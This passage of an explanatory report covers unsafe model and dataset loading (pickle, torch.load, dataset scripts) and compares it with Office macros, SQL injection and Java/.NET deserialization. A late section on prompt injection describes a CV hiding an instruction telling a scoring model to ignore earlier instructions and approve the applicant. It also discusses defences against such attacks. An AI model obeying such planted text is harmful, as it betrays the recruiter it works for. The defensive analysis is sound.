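But users wanted the one-line loading command, not the code behind it. If that is right, they should accept a safer method that requires no extra work and neglect one that does. That is roughly what happened. When Hugging Face made Parquet copies of existing datasets, the same one-line commands still worked for most of those datasets. With safetensors, owners of old models had to act, and most left the conversion requests open. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because some owners had probably just moved on to other work.

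Researchers' priorities and the appeal of easy sharing best explain how the practice began and spread, while backward compatibility best explains why it lasted after the toolmakers wanted to end it.

### Did people get used to breaking a rule?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets were not supposed to be damaged at all. When several flights returned safely with damaged seals, engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The idea fits machine learning only if people knew a rule, broke it repeatedly and saw no harm come of it.

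Python's manual plainly warns users to unpickle only data they trust. People still downloaded pickles from strangers in enormous numbers, and for most of them nothing bad seems to have happened. When Jiang and colleagues examined 63,182 model packages from August 2022, they found that the hub's antivirus scanner had flagged none of them. This is little evidence of safety, because general antivirus programs are poor at recognizing dangerous model files, but it could easily have reassured people.

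Inside a research team, however, the practice may have been untidy without breaking any rule. Elhage's researcher opens files that she or a nearby colleague wrote, and Python's warning allows that.

Even on a hub, users following the rule must decide whom they trust. Someone who downloads a popular model from a famous company can believe in good faith that they are following it, and the people Jiang and colleagues interviewed did treat popularity as a sign that a model could be trusted. Users of the early datasets library had even less chance to break the rule knowingly, because they typed the name of a dataset and the loader ran its script without a warning.

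Siddiq and colleagues call custom code on Hugging Face a "normalized practice", meaning that it has become common, without implying that anyone broke a rule. Most researchers had learned to use `torch.load` on their own checkpoints and kept using it when they began loading checkpoints from strangers.

Vaughan's idea fits some of the toolmakers better, because they had written the warnings and could see that their own software made them easy to ignore. Compatibility gave them a real reason to wait, so it is hard to tell whether they were patient or complacent. The most suggestive case is `torch.hub`, which by default ran unfamiliar code after only a warning. That default was supposed to be temporary, but it remained for at least two years after its announced end.

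## Historical comparison: office macros and the power of a default

Office workers were opening documents that contained programs, called macros, more than twenty years before PyTorch appeared. Microsoft relied on warnings for most of the time until 2022, when it began blocking macros by default in files from the internet. Security companies counted attacks before and after blocking replaced warnings.

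### Programs inside documents

A macro is a stored series of commands that Word, Excel or another Office program can run. In the University of Calgary's *Microsoft's New Anti-Malware Protocol*, an office worker describes writing one that connects a data-entry form to a spreadsheet. The macro is part of the file, so a colleague who receives the spreadsheet can use the form without installing anything.

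Some businesses built whole applications out of macros. Microsoft's *Protecting Office Documents from Macro Viruses* points out that such an application stops working if the user disables its macros. It also warns that a macro can do anything the macro language allows, including deleting files. That language is Visual Basic for Applications (VBA), though Excel also has an older one, XL4.

In September 1995, The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported on Concept, the first virus to spread through data files. Earlier viruses had to attach themselves to programs. Concept made Word documents hard to save but did little other damage. Microsoft had accidentally distributed it on a CD-ROM sent to hardware makers for testing Windows 95. A Microsoft manager called the virus "a wake-up call" and said that the same thing could happen to many other applications.

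Before Concept, almost all viruses had been written for DOS, Microsoft's older operating system, so it seemed that people could escape them by moving to a newer one. Virus Bulletin's *In the Beginning was the Word* (1996) explains why this would not work against macro viruses, which were stored in Word documents and could spread regardless of the operating system underneath.

### Asking the user

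Microsoft responded with a warning that appeared when someone opened a document with macros in Word 97: "Some macros may contain viruses that could harm your computer." According to Virus Bulletin (1999), the preselected button disabled the macros. Even with a clear warning and a cautious default, the user still had to judge whether the document was safe.

In March 1999 the Melissa virus showed how quickly a malicious macro could spread. It arrived in a Word document attached to an email, usually from someone the recipient knew, and mailed itself to people in the recipient's address book. CERT/CC (1999) received the first confirmed reports on a Friday, and by Monday Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers. One organization received 32,000 copies within 45 minutes.

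Melissa could infect a computer only if someone opened the attachment and allowed macros to run, so its victims had either accepted the warning or switched it off. CERT/CC noted in its advisory that Melissa did not exploit any new flaw in Word. That May, CERT/CC advised, "Disable macros by default."

By default, Word 2000 and 2002 ran only macros with a digital signature from a trusted source, according to a Microsoft security bulletin. Microsoft set this default two decades before the better-known one that blocked macros. But Microsoft's *Overview of security in the 2007 Office system* says that most IT departments, weighing security against productivity, instead chose a middle setting that asked users to decide. Most users then dismissed the warning to get on with their work, whether the file came from a stranger or a colleague.

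The prompts also appeared too often to be useful warnings. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Word macro viruses* includes a question from someone who never shared or downloaded files and wanted to stop Word's constant prompts.

In Office 2007, Microsoft tried to ask users fewer questions by opening documents immediately with macros disabled. A bar at the top led to an explanation of the risk and a way to enable the macros. In Office 2010, the bar had a single button, "Enable Content". Dormann (2016), in *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?*, called this "a step backwards" because the only obvious choice was the dangerous one. Users could still reach the explanation by clicking the words "Macros have been disabled", but Dormann, a security analyst, took a long time to notice that the words were clickable.

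Macro viruses were uncommon between 2004 and 2013 and then returned, according to a timeline in Lagadec's *Macro Pest Control* (2017). The dates only loosely support the idea that the strict default caused the quiet years and the one-click button caused the revival, since the button arrived about four years before the revival. Molyett, in *Macro intruders sneaking past Office*, attributes the earlier decline to users learning to disable macros.

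By March 2016, 98% of the Office-related threats that Microsoft's email protection service detected in businesses used macros. The figure comes from Microsoft's *New feature in Office 2016 can block macros and help prevent infection*, which introduced a setting that blocked macros in files from the internet and gave users no button to override it. Administrators had to turn the setting on. The most common request Microsoft received about the feature was to add it to Office 2013.

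### From option to default

In February 2022, Microsoft announced that it would turn this block on for everyone. Thurrott quotes Microsoft's Kellie Eickmeyer as saying that people "unknowingly enable" malicious macros despite the notification bar.

The block depends on the Mark of the Web, a label that Windows attaches to browser downloads and email attachments. If a file with this label contains macros, Office opens the file without running them and shows a red banner with a "Learn More" button. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* lists several exceptions, including macros signed by a publisher the organization trusts and files in folders it has marked as safe. A user can also remove the label in the file's properties, but this takes deliberate effort outside the document.

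| Office version | Macros from an unknown source | How a user could run them |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | Word asked before opening the file | Choose "Enable Macros" |
| 2000 to 2003 | Blocked by default | Lower the security setting |
| 2007 | Off, with a notification bar | Open the bar's dialog and enable them |
| 2010 to mid-2022 | Off, with a notification bar | Click "Enable Content" |
| Since July 2022 | Blocked if the file came from the internet | Remove the label in the file's properties |

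Preview users got the change in April 2022. Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default* (2022) reports that Microsoft withdrew it from the main release in early July "based on feedback". The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block* (2022) says Microsoft reversed course because some clients complained, and that security experts strongly objected to the reversal.

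Microsoft never said exactly what the complaints were. When it resumed on July 20, it said it had improved its instructions for cases such as files on network drives and on SharePoint, its document-sharing service. A reader commenting on a Sophos (2022) article gave an example of the irritation. The reader used to send macros to less skilled colleagues but now had to paste the code into an email with a page of instructions. The general release began on July 27, and the slowest-moving business customers received it in January 2023.

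### What the attack counts measure

Proofpoint, which filters email for businesses, groups malicious messages that its researchers have analyzed and linked into "campaigns". Its *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022) reports that use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. For VBA alone, the count fell from just under 70 campaigns a month to just over 21, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber criminals pivot away from macros as Microsoft changes bite* (2022).

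This decline happened before the block reached most users, so it can't have resulted from users failing to run macros. Sherrod DeGrippo of Proofpoint told Computer Weekly that attackers began looking for alternatives when Microsoft made its announcements. For the same reason, the July pause made no noticeable difference.

Other things changed during those months. Microsoft had disabled XL4 macros by default in January 2022, as Malwarebytes' *Microsoft takes macros out of the equation for five Office apps* (2022) notes, and Proofpoint's 66% figure covers both kinds of macro. A single large group of attackers could also affect the figures. XL4 use jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware was unusually busy, and Emotet's activity dropped in April.

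The drop was probably not temporary. IBM (2024) found 93% less spam with malicious VBA documents in 2023 than in 2022, and almost none after late March.

#### An option compared with a default

Researchers call a change like this a natural experiment because it allows a before-and-after comparison, though nobody designed it as a test. The most useful comparison is between blocking macros as an option, which Microsoft introduced in 2016, and blocking them by default. Cybersecurity Dive (2023) reports that Proofpoint still saw almost 700 VBA campaigns in 2021 and nearly as many with XL4. After Microsoft changed the defaults, macros almost disappeared from Proofpoint's data. Attackers gave up on macros only when people no longer had to turn on the block themselves. However, nobody seems to have published how many organizations used the option, so some of the difference could come from slow adoption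 of new Office versions.

Attackers had been good at persuading people to click "Enable Content" on the old prompt. After the block replaced it, they could have tried to talk people through the extra steps of unblocking a file, but most apparently expected to lose too many victims. This is indirect evidence of how the default affected users, because Proofpoint and IBM counted what attackers sent, not how many computers they infected.

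Attackers can also sometimes persuade people to take the extra steps. BetaNews' *Malicious URLs overtake attachments as top email threat* reports that ClickFix campaigns rose 400% in a year. These campaigns trick people into running a harmful command themselves, often to "fix" an invented problem.

#### Where the attackers went

While macros declined, campaigns using archive files, disk images and Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%, from about 70 a month to almost 200. That increase is larger than the fall in VBA campaigns, but the categories can overlap because an archive can contain a document with macros. The block clearly changed how attackers delivered malware, but it is much less certain whether it reduced the total amount.

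Attackers kept changing methods as these routes closed. Disk images lost popularity after a Microsoft update in November 2022, according to CyberScoop's *Cybercriminals have adapted since Microsoft’s decision to block macros* (2023), while IBM attributes the decline more to better email filters. Several groups then used files from OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, until about the time Microsoft restricted those too. Switching took effort, and one group that had relied almost entirely on macros tried as many as six methods in a single month.

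By the second quarter of 2026, malware made up only 4% to 6% of the malicious email payloads Microsoft detected, according to its *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026). Nearly all the rest were attempts to steal passwords. Microsoft describes the fall in malware as a long-term decline, so the macro block can explain only part of it.

### Macros and machine learning files

The two machine learning practices that most resemble macros are pickled checkpoints and Hugging Face's dataset scripts. In 2025, PyTorch restricted pickled checkpoints by default, and Hugging Face removed dataset scripts.

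| | Office macros | `torch.load` | Dataset scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people gained | Automated office work | One command to save almost any object | One command to load data in any format |
| Consent before the change | A prompt or a button | None, only warnings | None, then a warning from 2023 |
| What a block would break | Shared forms and business tools | Checkpoints with unusual contents | Datasets without a converted copy |
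| Time from first known abuse to a blocked default | 27 years (1995 to 2022) | At most 8 years (2017 to 2025) | At most 4 years (2020 to 2024) |

The last row measures the machine learning tools' response time from their release, because nobody could have abused them earlier. Even measured this way, their developers moved faster than Microsoft. The 27-year figure slightly overstates Microsoft's delay, since Office 2000 introduced a stricter default during that period. But Microsoft also had far more reason to hurry, because there were hundreds of macro campaigns a year by the end, whereas public studies had found only small numbers of malicious models.

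PyTorch's `weights_only` setting was optional for more than two years, and Microsoft's block was optional for six. Elhage's point that users saw no benefit from turning the setting on applies equally to office administrators. The history of macros suggests that more documentation or a clearer warning would not have achieved what the new default did.

A default protects users less when it is easy to override, and PyTorch's developers were more lenient about this than Microsoft. Office's red banner has no button for running the macros, while PyTorch's error message includes the setting that turns the restriction off. For a programmer, adding that setting is hardly more work than clicking "Enable Content", and it then applies to every file the program loads later. Hugging Face's trust flag for models has the same weakness, especially when users copy it from the sample code on a model's page.

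Someone else can also override the default for the user. IT departments relaxed the strict macro setting in the early 2000s, and the developers of Flair, a text-analysis library, switched off PyTorch's restriction in their loader.

Microsoft had an advantage that PyTorch's developers lacked. Because Windows labels files from the internet, Office could block macros in those files while still allowing them in a company's own spreadsheets. `torch.load` doesn't check where a file came from, so its restriction applies equally to a stranger's model and to a checkpoint that a researcher saved an hour ago. People therefore have good reasons to turn it off even when they load only their own files.

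#### Where the comparison fails

Most Office users were not programmers and couldn't have judged a macro even if they had read it. Microsoft eventually accepted that asking for their consent was pointless. A machine learning engineer can, at least in principle, read a model's Python script, so asking for consent is more reasonable. The surveys and forum posts contain little evidence that many engineers do read the scripts, and reading doesn't help with a pickle. Still, a company could require its engineers to review the script before anyone turns on the flag.

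Attackers also reach their targets differently. Macro campaigns sent files to so many people who hadn't asked for them that a small drop in the success rate mattered. People who download a model have usually gone looking for it. They are more willing to do extra work to make it run, so a block with an easy override would probably deter fewer of them.

People who want to use a model may also have no choice but to run its code. Someone who receives an invoice by email can read it with macros off, so most recipients lost nothing when macros were blocked in 2022. Dataset scripts were also usually unnecessary, since a converted copy worked just as well, but a model with a new architecture needs its code. Turning off `trust_remote_code` by default protects people who didn't know that a model came with a script, but everyone who wants that model will turn the flag on, even when the script is malicious.

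## Historical comparison: SQL injection and object deserialization

Macro attacks depended on persuading someone to open a document, but attackers can use SQL injection and unsafe object deserialization against a server without involving its users. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Object deserialization in Java and .NET is the closest equivalent to pickle, and both platforms' developers eventually decided to remove it.

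### A surname with an apostrophe

SQL is the language in which most programs send commands to databases. Suppose a company's staff directory has a search box for surnames. When someone types Lee, the program pastes the name into a command:

```
SELECT room FROM staff WHERE surname = 'Lee'
```

The quotation marks show the database where the value starts and ends. If someone types O'Brien, the command becomes:

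```
SELECT room FROM staff WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

When a program inserts the surname O'Brien between single quotation marks in a SQL command, the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark. It reads the surname as O, finds the stray word Brien after it, and reports an error. An ordinary search has changed the structure of the command. An attacker can deliberately enter text that produces a working command the programmer never intended. People have stolen and deleted entire databases this way.

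The database can't prevent this because it receives the program's command and the user's input already joined into one string. The program could double every apostrophe in the input, since SQL reads a doubled apostrophe as an ordinary character, but programmers would have to remember to do this for every value in every command. In *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI describe this kind of cleaning as brittle and often possible to bypass.

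They recommend parameterized queries, which keep the command and the value apart:

1. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the value would go: `SELECT room FROM staff WHERE surname = ?`
2. The database parses the command and works out how to carry it out. This fixes the command's structure.
3. The program sends the value, O'Brien, separately.
4. The database compares those seven characters with the surnames in the table. It never parses them as SQL, so the apostrophe has no special meaning.

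Some database libraries only imitate this by cleaning the value and inserting it into the query themselves. That is less robust, but the programmer still doesn't have to do it.

A placeholder can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column. If users can choose which column to sort by, the program has to check their choice against a fixed list of names. PyTorch's restricted loader does much the same when it looks up a function in its dictionary of approved ones.

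### Why the flaw outlived its remedy

Jeff Forristal, writing as "rain.forest.puppy", published the first well-known description of SQL injection in the online hacker magazine *Phrack* in December 1998. The article discussed Microsoft's database server, and according to Forristal, Microsoft did not consider the behavior a problem. Twenty years later, some NumPy users said that the behavior of `np.load` was not a problem either.

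Parameterized queries, the remedy, were already available when Forristal wrote. Java's standard database interface had included them since 1997, partly for speed, because a database can parse a command once and reuse it with many values. But MySQL, the free database behind a large share of websites, didn't support them until 2004. PHP's original functions for using MySQL, which many beginners learned from tutorials, never supported parameterized queries, and PHP's developers removed those functions only in 2015.

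SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025. David C, the NCSC technical director who wrote it, says that a decade of break-ins led to better defaults and that websites now rarely have the flaw.

This seems at first to conflict with MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), which ranks SQL injection second, up from third the year before. MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains CWE, a catalogue of the types of mistake that cause security flaws. The list ranks these types by how many published flaws each caused and how severe those flaws were on average. It draws on 39,080 records, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025).

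Those records mostly describe software products that many people install, whereas David C is writing about websites, whose owners often run their own code. An obscure product also adds as much to MITRE's count as a popular one. So SQL injection can be rare on the websites people visit and still common in the records.

The ranking changes when MITRE counts only flaws that attackers are known to have used. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* covers 182 of these. Deserialization of untrusted data rises from 15th on the general list to fifth, and SQL injection isn't in the top ten. MITRE suggests several possible reasons for such differences, including that code scanners find some flaws more easily and that attackers prefer flaws that let them run code. With only 182 cases, a few more or fewer could change the order.

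A flaw that attackers seldom use can still do great damage. In 2023 a criminal group used SQL injection against MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and affected thousands of organizations. CISA and the FBI responded in March 2024 by urging software companies to review their code and eliminate "this entire class of defect". They noted that others had been calling such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

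CISA and the FBI blame developers' inattention, which is fair but incomplete. Code that pastes text into a command usually passes its tests, unless a tester tries a name with an apostrophe, like O'Brien. An attacker needs only one unsafe query, even if the programmer wrote a hundred safe ones. The agencies seem to recognize this, because they also advise companies to give programmers libraries that use the safe method by default.

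Two years later, CISA was still making the same appeal. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws involve types of mistake that have been on MITRE's list nearly every year since 2019. CISA attributes their persistence to company culture rather than technical difficulty. But Help Net Security points out that the agency doesn't explain why years of voluntary pledges have achieved so little.

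### Rebuilding objects in Java and .NET

Java has had built-in serialization since 1997. A programmer marks a class (a type of object) as serializable, and Java can then write any object of that class to a file or send it to another program. The serialized data contains the names of the classes and the values inside each object. The receiving program finds those classes among its own code, creates the objects and fills in the values.

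When Java rebuilds an object from serialized data, it skips the class's constructor, the code that normally sets up a new object and checks its contents. For example, the constructor for a date range might reject an end date earlier than the start date, but Java will still rebuild a serialized range with those dates unless the programmer has written the check a second time. A class can also have its own code that runs while Java is rebuilding an object.

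An ordinary pickle loader calls any function a file names, whereas Java deserialization creates only objects whose classes someone has marked as serializable. Java's version could therefore be reasonably safe, provided none of those classes did anything dangerous while Java rebuilt their objects. But large Java programs contain thousands of classes from other people's libraries, and hardly anyone had checked them all.

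#### The 2015 disclosures

In January 2015 the security researchers Chris Frohoff and Gabriel Lawrence gave a talk called "Marshalling Pickles" ("marshalling" is another word for serialization). They showed that rebuilding certain objects from Apache Commons Collections, a widely used Java library, could run an attacker's commands. The talk got little attention until November, when Stephen Breen of FoxGlove Security showed that the problem affected five well-known server products, including Oracle's WebLogic and IBM's WebSphere. In many cases, anyone who could reach the server over a network could take control of it without a password.

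Oracle published an emergency alert within days. The volunteers who maintained the Apache library changed its defaults to block deserialization of the classes involved. They also argued that the real fault lay with programs that accepted serialized objects from untrusted sources, and that changing one library would not make those programs safe.

Many programs kept using the old version of the library. In November 2016, ransomware disabled ticket machines on San Francisco's public transit system, and passengers rode free for a weekend. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported that the attacker had tools for exploiting the WebLogic flaw, though this doesn't prove they were used there. Meanwhile, about 50 Google employees sent corrections to about 2,600 open-source projects that still depended on the vulnerable library. These corrections dealt with one library and did not change the serialization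 mechanism.

#### Oracle's verdict

In May 2018, Mark Reinhold, Oracle's chief architect for Java, called serialization "a horrible mistake in 1997", according to ADTmag's *Removing Serialization from Java Is a 'Long-Term Goal' at Oracle* (2018). He estimated that it had contributed to at least a third of all Java vulnerabilities, and possibly more than half. The estimate was an offhand answer to a conference question rather than a count, but he was well placed to know. He said that serialization's only appeal was its ease of use in simple cases, and that Java's developers had included it for that reason.

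OpenJDK's *Towards Better Serialization*, an exploratory paper from the project that develops Java, is more favorable about the original decision. It says that serialization let programs on different computers exchange objects almost effortlessly, and that Java would probably not have become dominant without it. Pickle can be defended similarly because it made PyTorch convenient for researchers while they were choosing between libraries.

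Java's developers have since added filters, which let a programmer list the classes that a program may rebuild. *JEP 290* (Riggs, 2016) proposed them for Java 9, and Oracle added them to three older versions in January 2017. A filter works much like PyTorch's approved list, except that each programmer has to write one. By default, Java still rebuilds any serializable object that an ordinary program receives. Oracle's manual *Addressing Deserialization Vulnerabilities* calls deserializing untrusted data "an inherently dangerous activity".

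The first proposal to remove serialization from Java is dated April 1, 2012, and rates its likely impact on Twitter as "High". In June 2025 a Java user asked the developers to label it an April Fools' joke, because a scientific paper had cited it seriously. Liang, an engineer at Oracle, replied in *Explicitly mark JEP 154 / JDK-8046144 as April Fools joke* (2025) that it wasn't a joke, and that the plan to remove serialization still stood but a replacement had to come first. That November, Oracle's developers were still presenting their design for a replacement, in Inside Java's *Serialization 2 0* (2025).

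#### Removing BinaryFormatter twice

Microsoft's .NET platform had a similar feature, BinaryFormatter, from its first release in 2002. In explaining why it removed the feature, Microsoft says any deserializer is "a security problem waiting to happen" if its input can specify which objects to create. The warning applies to text formats as well as binary ones, so it also covers the `_target_` line in a Hydra settings file.

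Microsoft first tried to drop BinaryFormatter in 2016 by leaving it out of .NET Core 1.0, a new version of the platform. In DevClass' *Microsoft makes breaking change in .NET 9 for security*, Barry Dorrans, who works on .NET security at Microsoft, says someone then copied the code from the older .NET Framework and published it as a package. Large customers also wrote to Microsoft's managers to complain that they couldn't move their programs to the new platform. Microsoft put BinaryFormatter back in version 2.0.

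The second attempt took longer. Microsoft announced a plan in 2020, gradually turned the feature off for more types of program, and made it fail by default in .NET 8 in 2023. In .NET 9, released in November 2024, Microsoft removed the working code. This time it also published a migration guide and a tool that reads old BinaryFormatter files without creating the objects they describe. Programmers who still need the old behavior can install a separate package, which Microsoft doesn't support and advises against.

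Some programmers objected in the comments below Microsoft's announcement. One asked why the company had removed BinaryFormatter entirely instead of fixing it. Microsoft replied that the flaw was in the design, and that any change big enough to fix it would have produced a different product. Another commenter said changes like this were why they stayed with .NET 3.5, which dates from 2007. They can keep using BinaryFormatter there because Microsoft has left it in the .NET Framework, where some of the company's own components depend on it.

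Microsoft's first attempt at removal failed largely because customers had nowhere to move their existing programs and data. Hugging Face avoided that problem by converting most of its old datasets to Parquet before it stopped running loading scripts. Java's developers are still waiting for a replacement for its serialization. In all three cases, the timetable depended more on users' existing programs and files than on how severe the danger was.

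### The simplest language that will do

Around 2011, the computer scientists Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus developed a general account of such failures, which they called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. They treat a program's valid inputs as a language with a grammar. The program should check the whole input against that grammar before acting on any of it, and reject anything that doesn't fit.

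Some grammars are much easier to check than others. A date such as 2025-01-29 is easy because it follows a fixed pattern of digits and hyphens. JSON is harder because its brackets can be nested to any depth, but a short program can still check it reliably. Full programming languages are the hardest. Mathematicians proved in the 1930s that no method can determine, for every possible program, what it will do when it runs. LangSec researchers therefore recommend using the simplest language that can do the job, because a more powerful one makes the input harder to check without benefiting the user.

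The staff directory's search box needs to accept only a very simple language, strings of characters. The programmer gives the user access to all of SQL by pasting the surname into a command. A parameterized query restricts the input to that simple language again by treating the value only as a string.

The same reasoning applies to the small table stored in safetensors and in pickle. In the 85-byte safetensors file, the header's length, the table's shape and the positions of its data must agree with one another and with the file's size. If they don't, the loader can reject the file before building anything. The format also forbids gaps in the data, so nobody can hide a second file in unused space.

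Listing the instructions in the 409-byte pickle is just as easy, since they contain no loops or jumps. Working out what the file does is harder, because that depends on what each function it calls does with the values it receives. One of those values is a 259-byte block that is itself a saved PyTorch file with more pickles inside. A person can work through this example by hand, but no checker can do the same for every function a pickle might name.

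This helps explain why some scanners in the *DITTO* tests flagged so many harmless files. These scanners predicted what a program would do from the names of the functions it called, a prediction that a safetensors loader never has to make.

PyTorch's restricted loader and PickleBall are compromises between pickle and a data-only format. In effect, each accepts only pickles written in a much smaller language.

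OpenJDK's developers reached a similar view while considering language design. In their paper, they argue that Java's serialization tries to reproduce any web of objects exactly, when nearly all programs only need to exchange data, and that many of its faults come from pursuing "that last .1%" of cases. They recommend "serialization of data, not objects". The 0.1% is a figure of speech, but Kellas and colleagues found that most popular pickle-only models needed nothing beyond PyTorch's approved list, which supports the general point.

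OpenJDK's paper also warns that switching to JSON is not enough if the program still has to rebuild complicated objects from it, because the checks on those objects matter more than the format. This is less of a problem for model weights, because a tensor is a block of numbers with a shape, and a loader can check it completely.

"The simplest language that will do" depends on what the file is for. Pickle may suit a researcher's own half-finished experiment, but a file of finished weights only needs to hold tables of numbers and their labels.

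LangSec also has limits. A program that checks input can itself have bugs, as the memory-corruption flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader showed. A file can also follow its grammar and still have false or harmful contents. For example, a Parquet table may have the wrong labels, and a safetensors file may hold a model that someone trained to misbehave.

### Why prompt injection is different

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so.

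This looks like SQL injection, since the recruiter's software has joined its own instructions and a stranger's text into one string. David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it leads people to expect a similar fix. A database treats commands and values differently, so its designers could provide a separate way to send each. A language model takes in one sequence of tokens, the pieces of text it works with, and predicts what comes next, with nothing to mark which tokens are commands and which are data. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterized queries prevent SQL injection.

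Developers can train models to prioritize certain instructions, or put markers around text from outside. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder but says they don't create a firm boundary. David C is more skeptical about filters that look for suspicious phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase.

The NCSC prefers the comparison with a "confused deputy", a program with extensive permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. If developers can't rule out such tricks, they should limit what the program can do. One of David C's recommendations is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For instance, a model that reads emails from strangers shouldn't have access to tools that those strangers couldn't use themselves.

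The argument describes current models well but is weaker as a prediction about whole systems. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, whose design places a boundary outside the model. One model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text, but its answers can only fill in values in that program. This is close to a parameterized query, since the program fixes the steps before the second model reads the text. The untrusted text can still make a value wrong, and the design doesn't suit tasks in which the model has to read the text before it can decide what to do.

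The NCSC's distinction is encouraging for model files because loading weights is the older kind of problem, where designers can completely separate data from instructions. The safetensors format does this.

### Old failures and new ones

| | Why code was allowed | First warning | Remedy | Year the default changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macros | To automate office work | 1995 | Block macros in files from the internet | 2022 | Users can unblock a file |
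| SQL injection | By accident, because pasting text was easy | 1998 | Parameterized queries | No single year | Programmers can still paste text into commands |
| Object deserialization | To exchange whole objects between programs | Before 2015, but widely noticed only then | Lists of allowed classes, or data-only formats | .NET: 2023, with removal in 2024. Java: not yet | The .NET Framework and Java's built-in serialization |
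| Pickle | To save almost any object with one command | By 2003 | Restricted loaders and safetensors | NumPy: 2019. PyTorch: 2025 | `torch.save` still writes pickles, and users can lift the restriction |
| Loading scripts | To prepare any dataset or define any model | Models: 2021. Datasets: 2023 | Parquet copies for datasets, consent for models | Datasets: 2024, with removal in 2025. Models: consent from the start | New model designs still need code |

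Pickle repeats the failure of Java and .NET serialization almost exactly. In each case, developers wanted to save arbitrary objects without extra work, so they let the file determine what the loader would build. Python's developers knew of the danger early, and had given up on checking pickles 12 years before the Java disclosures. By the time PyTorch appeared in 2017, those disclosures had been in the news for more than a year, and Microsoft had already tried once to drop BinaryFormatter. PyTorch's developers could have chosen a plainer, existing format as the default for weights.

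Settings files that name code to run have the same problem as serialized objects, even though they are plain text. Hydra's developers adopted the same remedy, a list of permitted functions.

SQL injection is a looser match. Each vulnerable query is one programmer's mistake, whereas a loader that runs pickles is working as designed. This should make the machine learning problem easier to fix, because PyTorch's developers could protect most of their users by changing one function, `torch.load`, while no database company can rewrite its customers' queries. But restricting `torch.load` stopped some existing files from opening, whereas switching to parameterized queries leaves stored data unchanged.

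Dataset scripts were a milder case, because tables could replace most of them. Scripts that define new models have no close parallel among the older failures, because the code is part of what the user wants. They are more like ordinary software packages, which people have always had to trust or isolate, but they were delivered in a new way, through a function that seemed only to fetch a model.

The weights themselves pose the one problem with no real precedent here. A database row or a spreadsheet cell does nothing until a program uses it, and people can usually read it and see what it means. The loader treats weights as plain numbers too, but they determine how a model behaves, and nobody can yet read them well enough to rule out harmful behavior. If the model writes code or commands that another program runs, even a perfectly safe file format can't make that output safe.

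## Incident reports: what happened when loading was abused

Attackers had already abused office macros and Java serialization, so there was good reason to expect that they would eventually abuse machine learning files too. By the end of 2026 several cases were public, though they fit the warnings less closely than the headlines suggest. The clearest example, a pair of models built to steal passwords from anyone who loaded them, has no known victims. The most serious, an intrusion at Hugging Face, started with malicious datasets but apparently not with a loading script.

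### An intern at ByteDance

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models. The news followed a wave of posts on Chinese social media (Fortune, 2024). According to rumors, the interference affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and caused losses of more than ten million dollars. Futurism mentions another rumor, that the intern had gone to jail. ByteDance called the online claims "seriously exaggerated". It said the intern had disrupted one research project but had not affected official projects or the rest of the business (TechNode, 2024). The company had a reason to play down the damage, and outsiders couldn't check either version.

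ByteDance gave its staff more detail in an internal notice on November 5, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's report *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026). The company accused a former intern surnamed Tian of writing and altering code to attack the project's training jobs in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. People at ByteDance told 凤凰网 that the company at first left the matter to Tian's university, but decided to sue because he kept denying the sabotage and blamed another intern.

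ByteDance filed the suit in Beijing that November, asking for a public apology and 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. Suing an intern for so much is unusual in China, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). The court ordered Tian Keyu to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his wages, according to Bloomberg reporters who had seen the ruling and whose report was relayed in 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The ruling isn't final because ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still under way in October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

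That month Tian told his side of the story on a podcast, and five former colleagues replied under their own names in a long document. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, sets out the competing versions:

| Whose account | Period in 2024 | What Tian did |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | June and July | Attacked a research project's training jobs by writing and altering code |
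| Tian | About ten days | Stopped or stalled another intern's jobs about five times |
| Former colleagues | March to the end of July | Sabotaged two projects by altering shared files and code |

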